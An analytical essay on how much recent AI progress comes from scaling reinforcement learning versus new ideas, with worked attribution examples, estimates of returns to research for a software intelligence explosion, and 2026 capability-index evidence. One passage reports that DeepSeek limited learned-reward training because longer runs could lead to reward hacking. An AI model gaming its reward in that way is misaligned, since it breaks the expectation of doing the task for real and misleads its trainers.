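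The advantage formula also helps explain why the same method can fail on a weak model. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all match the group average, and the algorithm favors none of them. Before RL, R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME. A model with that chance of solving a problem will get at least one of 16 attempts right 93% of the time (1 − 0.844¹⁶). A weaker model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will produce a right answer in fewer than 2% of groups.

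DeepSeek attributes much of the strong start to its pretraining data. The data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many worked solutions and could produce plausible attempts for RL to select from. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its model may have learned from them indirectly.

On this account, earlier researchers could have had the right idea and gained little from it. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. But how strong the model must be depends on the tasks. Bansal and colleagues found that RL improved a small model's school mathematics after very little pretraining, though unreliably. A strong model was not enough by itself either, since researchers had tried search methods on language models before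 o1 with only modest success.

Most of the ingredients therefore existed before o1, and some of their value came from the scale of pretraining. The new parts were their combination, the settings that kept long training runs stable, and the evidence that the combination worked.

### How much of the step from o1 to o3 was algorithmic?

OpenAI had already made the basic discovery behind its reasoning models by the time it trained o3. In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked how much of o3's improvement over o1 was algorithmic progress, and called the question "somewhat a mess to answer". The answer depends partly on what counts as algorithmic.

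Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much improvement the growth in training compute can explain and attributing the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that the growth in inputs doesn't explain. Greenblatt reasoned similarly when he judged that most of the progress of the previous two years was algorithmic. He thought a developer with the latest methods and only as much compute as GPT-4 used could train a model not much worse than o3.

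That may be true, but it supports the new-ideas explanation less than it seems to. A developer can keep its total compute fixed and move some of it from pretraining to RL without discovering anything. Anyone who tracks only total compute will count any resulting improvement as algorithmic, because the change in total compute can't explain it. Catch-up scaling can therefore be mistaken for new ideas.

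The remainder also includes better data. Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is therefore a misleading name. For reasoning models, the most important new data are environments, and Greenblatt thought OpenAI had probably needed many more of them to get from o1 to o3.

### Are environments research or capital?

Companies can get more environments in several ways, which differ in what a larger supply costs. The table follows Greenblatt's reasoning.

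| Source of new environments | Main cost of a larger supply | What it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| A program that researchers write to generate tasks | A few researchers' time | Research |
| A model that generates tasks by a method researchers designed | Compute | Research for the method, training compute for running it |
| Staff or contractors who build tasks by hand | Wages | Capital |
| A supplier of finished tasks | The purchase price | Capital |

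Greenblatt keeps hand-built and purchased environments apart from algorithms partly because a company can buy more environments as it buys chips. Another reason is that a better algorithm works like a multiplier on training compute, and environments don't do this cleanly.

DeepSeek's work on programming problems is an example of the research end. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems from two websites that don't publish their test cases. It had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate test cases. It then used solutions known to be correct to remove faulty cases, and kept those remaining cases that exposed mistakes in solutions known to be wrong. This mainly required some careful design and a little compute, and the same procedure would work on many more problems.

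A single dataset can also mix the categories. To make readable examples of reasoning for R1, DeepSeek paid people to rewrite some of R1-Zero's working in a more natural style. It then gave those rewrites to a language model as examples for rewriting more, and had people check the output. The project's cost could count as wages, compute or research.

Public figures on spending don't separate these categories either. Epoch AI puts the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars, including RL environments, and notes that the data supplier Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that companies would not spend billions a year on expert human data unless it improved their best models. This is a fair inference, but it doesn't show how large the improvement was. The totals also cover worked examples and expert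 annotation, and nobody outside the companies knows how much was spent on RL environments.

Greenblatt didn't know which of these sources had supplied most of o3's additional environments, so we can't say whether those environments count as new ideas or more compute.

### Four scores and no unique split

Even with perfect records and agreed categories, the gain may have no unique division. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company tests two recipes at two levels of RL compute, with these scores:

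| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 20 | 30 |
| New recipe | 35 | 80 |

When the company moves from the old recipe with low compute to the new recipe with high compute, the score rises by 60 points, from 20 to 80. If we count the extra compute first, it accounts for 10 points (from 20 to 30), and the new recipe accounts for the other 50. If we count the recipe first, it accounts for 15 points (from 20 to 35), and compute accounts for the other 45. People who agree on all four scores can therefore attribute either 17% or 75% of the gain to compute, depending on which change they count first.

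The two changes reinforce each other, as training and longer answers do in the Claude comparison. Separately they add 10 and 15 points. Another 35 points appear only when both changes are made, and whichever change we count second gets credit for them.

One solution is to average over the two orders, which gives what economists call the Shapley value. Compute then gets 27.5 points and ideas get 32.5. This treats both causes alike and the parts add up to the whole, but it simply cuts the 35 shared points in half. Each share is also smaller than what the company would have lost without that cause. It would have scored 30 without the new recipe, a loss of 50 points, and 35 without the extra compute, a loss of 45. The two losses add up to 95 points, more than the entire gain.

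Converting scores to odds doesn't remove the difficulty in this example. The new recipe alone multiplies the odds of solving a problem by 2.2, and compute alone multiplies them by 1.7. If the two effects multiplied together, the final score would be 48, not 80. Treating environments as a third cause makes the gain harder to divide, because there are then eight combinations to test and six orders in which to count the causes.

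The order matters much less where causes hardly interact. The nearest thing to a complete table of this kind comes from pretraining. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han published *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined seven model recipes with seven sets of training text from 2019 to 2025 and trained a small model on every combination with the same compute. The sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and a fixed effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores, and the remainder included noise as well as any interaction. With a slightly larger compute budget, better data gave the same gain as using 12 times as much compute, and better recipes gave the same gain as using 3.7 times as much.

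The gain divides less cleanly when we measure it in compute. If the two gains were independent in compute terms, they would multiply to about 44-fold over the six years, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the same period. Patel and Han trained each combination in the grid only once, with far less compute than leading models use, and did no RL.

### Ideas that are worth more at larger scale

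In the four-score example, the new recipe adds 15 points at low compute and 50 at high compute. This kind of innovation is scale-dependent, meaning its benefit grows with compute.

The most detailed study of such innovations also concerns pretraining. An earlier analysis estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this reduction to particular innovations. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested improvements together, including the change of basic design described below, reduced it by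 a factor of 7.9 at the smallest scale.

Multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. When parts depend on each other like this, removing one at a time will overestimate what each contributed, just as the two losses in the four-score example add up to more than the gain. The same method can underestimate contributions when improvements overlap, as several did in the ScaleRL experiments of Khatri and colleagues.

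Since small improvements could not explain a factor of 22,000, the researchers next examined whether the large ones grew with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. They trained both in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

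loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the loss no model can get below. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower one. Based on the fitted curves, the advantage is about 77 for the largest budgets of 2017.

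Extending the curves to a typical large budget of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gave a total gain of a factor of 3,360. The change from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributed a factor of 352. Correcting how developers divided pretraining compute between larger models and more text (the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling) contributed another 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the researchers divided the gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives 88% of it to the first two changes, which are scale-dependent.

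The exact total is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments reached only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the total depends on extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves still matching the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. In these checks, most of the gain still came from the two scale-dependent changes.

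A discovery can therefore keep appearing as new progress for years. Suppose the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large in 2025 as in 2018, only because models had grown. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the usual method would record an extra tenfold algorithmic gain over those years, even if researchers had found nothing new. The choice of baseline matters just as much. For one series of increasingly large models, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

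The Chinchilla correction also resembles the growth of RL. In both cases, developers had been putting too much compute into one input and too little into another, and they gained by changing the balance. Gundlach and colleagues count the Chinchilla correction as algorithmic progress because someone had to discover the better balance. By the same convention, the discovery that RL deserved a larger share of compute would count as a new idea, and scaling up RL would be how developers applied it.

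### Is reinforcement learning one of these ideas?

Gundlach and colleagues can't answer this, because their study ends in 2023 and leaves out RL and all other post-training. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, Forethought considers it rather likely that RL on checkable problems helps more at larger scale, partly because a weak model rarely earns a reward. But it calls the evidence suggestive and notes that nobody has measured how the benefit of RL grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

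Other innovations become less valuable as models grow. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at small scale but did harm with enough compute. This is a reason for caution about Patel and Han's results. Patel and Han suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text.

Epoch AI also points out that models improved over about a year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to explain with an idea that needs more compute to produce gains. It thinks better data is the more likely cause. Catch-up scaling is another possible explanation, because RL compute can grow many times over while total training compute hardly changes.

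If the gains from RL depend strongly on scale, much of the improvement since 2024 is like the 35 shared points in the example. The discovery and the large amount of RL compute would each have contributed far less without the other, and the discovery also depended on large pretrained models.

### An experiment that would fill the four cells

OpenAI already has two of the four scores for the step from o1 to o3, one for o1's recipe with o1's RL compute and one for o3's recipe with ten times as much. To get the other two, it would need to train a model with o1's recipe and o3's compute, and another with o3's recipe and o1's compute. All four models should start from the same pretrained model, use the same environments and answer under the same token limits. Since o3 may have had a better pretrained model than o1 and probably had more environments, OpenAI might also have to repeat the two original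 runs.

The run with the new recipe and little compute is cheap, but a company has little commercial reason to pay for the expensive run, which would use ten times the compute on an old recipe that the company believes is worse.

An outside group could do the experiment on a smaller scale. R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours. Two runs of that size and two a tenth as large would need about 220,000 chip-hours, or $440,000 at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour. Testing a second set of environments would double the cost, and repeating runs to see how much scores vary by chance would add more.

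The old recipe would need as much tuning as the new one. In DeepSeek's comparison of algorithms, GRPO had a large advantage over PPO at its default setting, but most of that advantage disappeared when that setting was changed. The tests should also include tasks unlike those in training. Forethought argues that much of RL's value comes from improvements that carry over to other tasks, and it knows of no clear public measure of this.

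For the earlier step, from GPT-4o to o1, the researchers would first have to decide what the old recipe was. One candidate is RL with rewards from a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer. DeepSeek used such rewards in only the last 400 steps of R1's final RL stage, because it found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. With that recipe, ten times as much compute might have barely improved the model, or even made it worse. Nearly all the value of extra RL compute in o1 would then have depended on the new method. By the step from o1 to o3, the method already worked, so extra compute could improve the model much more without another discovery.

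## How does the attribution change the inferred returns to research?

A forecaster who counts the gain from a larger RL budget as software progress will overestimate the returns to research. The size of the error depends on how much the extra RL compute contributed and on how many years of progress the forecaster averages that gain over.

### What r measures, and why 1 is the threshold

Comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort gives a number called r, the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency doubles if r = 1, quadruples if r = 2, and rises by about 40% if r = 0.5.

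The value of the returns to research matters most for the question of what would happen if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this loop with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the chips can then run two researchers instead of one. Whether later doublings come faster or slower depends on how many papers they require.

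| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 2, then 2, then 2 | 1 |
| 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the first row, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the last row, the workforce grows faster, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter only if r is above 1.

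Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in about the first ten months, before the slowdown becomes severe.

Forethought's later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a median estimate of 1.2 for r, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The range allows either outcome, and the median is only just above the threshold of 1. The paper's fuller model also accounts for people getting in each other's way when many work in parallel, which makes the acceleration gentler but leaves the threshold unchanged. At the median values, each doubling initially takes only about 3% less time than the last.

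### How a larger RL budget gets counted as research

Researchers often describe progress with a quantity called effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as follows:

effective compute = efficiency gain from software × training compute

Analysts then credit software with whatever the growth in training compute doesn't explain.

The developer described earlier, who raises RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, increases total training compute by a factor of only 1.09. In the two-input example above, tenfold more RL on the same pretrained model had the same effect as 1.8 times as much total compute when RL's weight, b, was 0.25. An analyst who tracks only total compute divides 1.8 by 1.09 and records a 1.6-fold improvement in software. With b = 0.5, the recorded improvement is 2.9-fold. In both cases, the developer only ran the same methods for longer.

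The step from o1 to o3 shows how large the error could be in a real case. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures AI progress in standard deviations of human performance. It estimates that GPT-4 was about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams, and that ten times as much effective compute brings a similar gain, with a wide margin of error. o3 was also about one standard deviation better than o1 on AIME and on Codeforces, a programming competition site, and Redwood Research counts this step as a tenfold increase in compute. But if the increase applied only to RL, as Epoch AI argues, total training compute may have grown far less. The analyst would then credit software with a gain of about 9-fold if RL started at 1% of pretraining compute, or 5.5-fold if it started at 10%, where total compute would have grown 1.8-fold.

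Both tests are in mathematics and programming, where RL helps most, so the error for general capability is probably smaller. Software may also deserve some of the credit it gets, since OpenAI could have improved its methods between the two models.

The error reverses once RL is large. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total compute by 5.5. With b = 0.5, that increase is equivalent to only a 3.2-fold increase in total compute, so the analyst would record a decline in software efficiency even though the developer's methods had not got worse.

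Analysts could avoid both errors by treating RL compute as a separate input, but developers publish too little about it. Largely for this reason, according to Epoch AI, none of the software-progress estimates it reviewed fully captures post-training improvements. An estimate therefore includes more or less of the RL gain depending on the models and years it covers, and one based only on pretraining includes none.

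### A worked example

The next example uses an outside forecaster's rough estimates for OpenAI from January 2023 onwards. Total staff grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, and compute for experiments grew by a factor of 3.7. The estimate for software progress is a factor of 10 a year, which is also Epoch AI's best guess. At that rate, a given capability needs a tenth as much training compute each year.

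When research effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, the cumulative total grows at that rate too. So we can estimate r by dividing one growth rate by the other, with both as logarithms:

r = ln(yearly factor of software progress) / ln(yearly factor of research effort)

If only staff work counts as research effort, r = ln(10)/ln(2.3) = 2.76. If only experiment compute counts, r = ln(10)/ln(3.7) = 1.76. Any mixture of the two gives a value in between, so r is well above 1 in every case.

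If catch-up scaling supplied a factor of 3 of the tenfold yearly progress, software progress proper was only 10/3, or about 3.3 times a year, because the factors multiply. The table shows how two such corrections change r. Both are illustrative, as nobody has measured the true factor.

| Yearly factor from catch-up scaling | Software progress left | r if only staff count | r if only experiment compute counts |
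|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 2.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 3.3 times | 1.45 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 2 times | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Because r depends on the logarithm of progress, removing a factor of 3 from a tenfold gain cuts r by slightly less than half. That moves r across the threshold if only experiment compute counts, and removing a factor of 5 does so in both cases.

The newer estimate of software progress, 10× a year, is about three times the older estimate of 3× a year. Epoch AI thinks progress may have sped up in recent years as post-training became more important. If catch-up scaling caused all of that acceleration, dividing the newer estimate by about 3 would be the right correction. But the older estimate covered only pretraining, so some of the gap may come from measuring different things.

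The inputs are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% interval for software progress runs from 2 to 50 times a year, which by itself puts the staff-only r between 0.83 and 4.7. Removing a factor of 5 has the same effect as moving from Epoch's best guess to the bottom of its interval. The staff figure covers everyone at OpenAI, including sales and product teams, so r should be higher if research staff grew more slowly than the rest. Hiring also accelerated around the release of ChatGPT, and cumulative effort takes time to catch up, which again makes the formula's answer too low.

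### Spreading a one-off gain over more years

The corrections in the table assume that catch-up scaling supplied the same factor every year. Over three years, a factor of 3 a year compounds to 27, and a factor of 5 to 125. Those totals are hard to reach by changing the balance between pretraining and RL. In the two-input example, the largest gain was 50-fold, for a developer that started with an RL share of 0.01% and b = 0.5. With b = 0.25, it was less than 6-fold. The larger correction is therefore plausible for a single year of rapid RL scaling but not for the whole period since January 2023.

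Suppose instead that catch-up scaling brought a single tenfold gain. This equals Ho and Berg's central estimate for the entire improvement from early reasoning training, so new ideas and longer answers would have contributed nothing to that improvement. A tenfold gain spread over n years contributes a factor of 10^(1/n) a year.

| Years of progress averaged | Yearly factor from the one-off gain | r if only staff count | r if only experiment compute counts |
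|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.84 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.21 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.49 | 1.58 |

The table keeps the other growth rates fixed to isolate the effect of the period's length, although nobody claims that software has improved tenfold a year for a decade. The one-off gain halves r over two years but hardly matters over ten. A forecaster who uses only the most recent data because the industry has changed so much is therefore most exposed to the error.

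For the three years or so covered by the OpenAI figures, even this generous correction leaves r above 1 on either measure of effort.

### Where reinforcement learning enters Forethought's estimate

Forethought's median of 1.2 depends much less on recent progress in language models. Forethought started from a study of image recognition and made a series of adjustments, several of them based on judgement.

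| Step in Forethought's estimate | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition, compared with the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer work at ever larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

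RL for reasoning enters at the third step, where Forethought multiplies r by 1.45 for post-training and mentions o1 as an example. The later steps reduce r roughly in proportion, so dropping the third step would lower the final median to about 0.83, and dropping half of it, in logarithmic terms, would lower the median to almost exactly 1.

This shows how close the median is to the threshold, but not that the true value is lower. The factor of 1.45 also covers fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools, none of which depend on RL having been neglected. The factor was a judgement about such methods in general, and Forethought had already allowed for strong diminishing returns from applying them to the same underlying model.

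The fifth step resembles the correction for catch-up scaling. When hardware grows, researchers can find methods that work only at the new scale and that nobody has had a chance to look for. To remove this advantage, Forethought compared two measures of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months on one measure and every 16 months on the other, which tracked the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Forethought therefore multiplied r by 9/16. Progress that depends on growing compute was already a recognised problem before anyone applied the same reasoning to RL.

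### Should the gain come out at all?

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a steady trend is the sum of many separate advances, which suggests that the gains from RL should stay in the trend. He adds that companies keep moving effort between areas as they learn what works, and that the past trend already includes the benefits of these shifts. Without RL, companies would have put the same effort into something else that was probably not much worse. If we removed RL because it was a one-off, we would also have to remove every earlier advance of that kind, and there would be little progress left to explain.

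This is a good objection to removing the whole gain but a weaker one to removing part of it, because Greenblatt thinks that RL and reasoning models probably made progress somewhat faster than the trend in 2025. On his account, only the excess is unusual. If the trend alone would have brought a factor of 7 a year (an invented figure) instead of 10, r would be 2.34 counting only staff and 1.49 counting only experiment compute.

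His argument also relies on new advances arriving on time. He counts perhaps two advances in about twenty years that massively broke the trend (deep learning at scale and possibly large-scale pretraining), and he doesn't include RL. Smaller advances come more often, but he accepts that they could dwindle. He attributes their steady arrival to exponential growth in research effort, so the trend is poor evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped.

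Researchers also deserve credit for discovering that RL was worth scaling, as they do for the Chinchilla correction. Suppose catch-up scaling supplied a factor of 3 a year and we credit half of it, again in logarithmic terms, to that discovery. The correction for catch-up scaling then shrinks from 3 to 1.7, and r becomes 2.10 if we count only staff or 1.34 if we count only experiment compute.

The small amount of earlier research on RL complicates the calculation further. Suppose a company has done 2,000 researcher-years of work, only 100 of them on RL, and then doubles its software efficiency by putting another 100 into RL. Its effort on RL has doubled, so r for RL is 1, but its total effort has grown by only 5%, so r for the whole company is about 14. If r for RL stays at 1, the next two doublings of efficiency take 200 and 400 researcher-years, and the company-wide r falls to 7.6 and then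 4.3. Research in a neglected area can thus be very productive at first, but each further gain takes more work as the area matures. AI researchers could repeat the early gains that took little work only by finding new neglected areas.

The case for removing the gain is strongest when total compute is fixed, because a developer can then gain from rebalancing it only once. In the two-input example, rebalancing from a 1% RL share was worth a factor of 1.8 or 5, or roughly one or two doublings. By comparison, Forethought equates three years of recent AI progress with a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or ten doublings. If companies have already found a good balance by the time AI systems can do all the research, those systems won't get the one or two doublings from rebalancing.

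Greenblatt points to another reserve of this kind. He says companies often make mistakes in their largest training runs because they keep moving to bigger clusters of chips. If compute stopped growing, they could still gain for a while by running the same training properly. He finds it hard to imagine that this is worth more than a factor of 4, or about half a year of progress.

### When software progress depends on training scale

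Epoch AI's 2026 assessment contains arguments for both a higher and a lower r. Earlier estimates of r, including Forethought's, used software progress of about 3 times a year. Epoch now thinks the rate is closer to 10 times a year and says this should raise r several-fold. By the formula above, the increase is only about 2.1-fold, because r depends on the logarithm of progress.

The argument for a lower r is that some innovations become more valuable as training runs grow, as the previous section described for the Transformer. According to Epoch, existing models of a software explosion attribute software progress either to research effort alone or to both research effort and experiment compute, and none explicitly includes larger training runs as a cause. If larger runs caused much of the progress, these models overstate research's contribution, much as they do with catch-up scaling. The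 two errors have different sources, however, because only the gains from scale-dependent innovations require total training compute to grow.

The August 2026 note from Forethought quantifies the second error. The extended curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 if training compute grows as it actually did, but only a 155-fold gain if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With compute fixed, efficiency takes about 13 months to double instead of about 7, so r would be about half as large for the same growth in research effort. Even the slower rate depends almost entirely on the change from the LSTM to the Transformer. These figures cover only pretraining.

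*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. It uses a theoretical model and the steady growth of both time horizons and compute between 2019 and 2025 to derive that the two must grow in proportion, and it projects substantial delays if compute growth slows. But research staff also grew over those years, so the trends alone can't show which input mattered. The conclusion depends on the theory and on experimental evidence that the paper calls limited.

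Forethought's note also explains how scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. Each new scale of compute may make previously useless methods work, so a loop that starts with much larger training runs might yield more discoveries than past research has. In that case, estimates of r based on the past would be unreliable and could be too high or too low. Epoch AI adds that better data, including RL environments, might improve models without larger training runs. Overall, Epoch AI still considers a software explosion possible, but less likely than it did before studying the question.

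### Which r answers which question

An r meant to measure how productive AI research has been should include the discovery of RL for reasoning, and arguably the decision to scale it, because research staff made the discovery and worked out how to spend the compute. For OpenAI, r is 1.76 to 2.76 with no correction, or 1.17 to 1.84 after removing a one-off tenfold gain spread over three years. The lower range is better for forecasting the next few years if no comparable neglected input is found and staff and compute keep growing as before.

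Estimating what more research would achieve with compute fixed requires a second adjustment. The 1.76 is the return if all research progress comes from experiment compute. In that case, extra researchers without extra compute would achieve nothing, and the r that matters for the loop would be zero. More generally, we have to multiply the return on all research effort by staff's share of that effort. Forethought's median assumptions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* give staff and experiment compute equal weight, which would imply a large reduction in the OpenAI example. Yet the same paper lowers r only from 4 to 3 when it adjusts for experiment compute that stops growing. Its argument is that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't run many more of these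 experiments today than they could before.

The next table applies both versions to the OpenAI example. The first halves the return on mixed effort, and the second multiplies the staff-only figure by three quarters.

| Yearly factor removed for catch-up scaling | r at fixed compute, equal weights | r at fixed compute, Forethought's smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 2.07 |
| 2.2 (a tenfold gain over three years) | 0.72 | 1.38 |
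| 3 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

All of these values would be lower if we also corrected for innovations that depend on training scale. With equal weights, even a modest correction for catch-up scaling takes r below 1. With Forethought's smaller reduction, r stays above 1 unless catch-up scaling contributed a factor of more than about 3.3 a year. So whether the loop accelerates in this example depends at least as much on how badly researchers need extra compute for experiments as on how we divide the gains from RL.

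## Did progress slow as reinforcement learning compute caught up?

If catch-up scaling produced most of the gains, progress should have slowed once reinforcement learning used a large share of training compute. By late November 2026, no broad measure of capability showed a clear slowdown, and Anthropic's models seemed to be improving faster than before. This counts against the strongest version of the scaling explanation, in which developers had little else to drive progress. It is much weaker evidence against milder versions, because several other inputs grew at the same time.

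### What forecasters expected

In the May 2025 forecast described at the start, Epoch AI expected growth in RL compute to slow to about fourfold annually, perhaps within a year, and thought progress might slow with it. A shortage of suitable problems might hold RL back sooner.

In the same month, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there was room to scale RL compute to about 30 times o3's. He guessed that performance on practical tasks such as software engineering would keep rising steadily for at least two or three more tenfold increases in RL compute. He expected much more algorithmic progress, but left open whether overall progress would slow substantially once RL had used up the spare compute.

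By November 2025, Ord expected "another jump or two" in reasoning from 10 or 100 times more RL than GPT-5 had received. He thought most further gains from reasoning training after that would require ever longer answers.

The table shows when RL compute would have stopped being cheap to scale if it had kept growing tenfold every three to five months, the pace Epoch considered.

| Forecast | Room left for cheap growth | End of cheap growth |
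|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Until RL matches the largest training runs | Perhaps by May 2026 |
| Greenblatt, May 2025 | 30 times o3's RL compute | August to November 2025 |
| Ord, November 2025 | 10 to 100 times GPT-5's RL compute | November 2025 to June 2026 |

Any slowdown should therefore have appeared during 2026, but its size is harder to predict. When growth in RL compute slows from tenfold every four months to fourfold a year, the number of tenfold increases per year falls from 3 to 0.6. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount to a model's score, the yearly gain from scaling RL falls by 80%. Overall progress would then fall by 40% if RL scaling had supplied half of it, or by 20% if it had supplied a quarter.

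### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. This was 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. The acceleration apparently began five months before o1-preview came out, so RL may not explain all of it, although the estimated start date can easily be a few months off.

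Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of progress since 2023 and found that progress had sped up on three: an index of mathematics benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two straight lines fitted each of these three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

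The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

Epoch published the report in April 2026, when RL compute at the largest developers may have only just caught up. Its method was also poorly suited to finding a slowdown, because none of the eight kinds of curve Epoch compared allowed for a trend that sped up in 2024 and then slowed.

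Later scores are more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jaeho Lee's earlier breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166.

| Model | Released | ECI | Average pace |
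|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 18 points a year since Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 to 169 | 15 to 18 points a year since GPT-5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 19 points a year since GPT-5 |

Progress after GPT-5 was about as fast as before it, even though the earlier period included the one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's own figures are similar. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

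These figures don't clearly rule out a slowdown. If the best score had risen by 15 points a year until RL caught up in May 2026, and progress had then immediately returned to 8 points a year, the best score would have been about 164 when Astra came out in September. That is only 2 points below Epoch's first figure for Astra, which Epoch later revised by more than 2 points. The score for Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, also changed, from 164 in Lee's breakdown to 166 in the October newsletter by Mantell and Stewart (2026), also called *The Epoch Brief*.

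Fable 5.2's score of 174 is harder to explain, because on the same assumptions the best score in early November would have been about 165. Bogaart and colleagues note that the score is above the trend for reasoning models, but they call it "just one data point".

A single index can also hide uneven progress. In Lee's breakdown, Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that scored highest on the ECI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

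### Faster progress inside Anthropic

The best evidence against a slowdown comes from one developer, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR interviewed the company's staff and studied its internal data, including unreleased models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

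METR's comparison period, which began in March 2024, includes the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Catch-up scaling should have helped most around then, yet progress was faster afterwards. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

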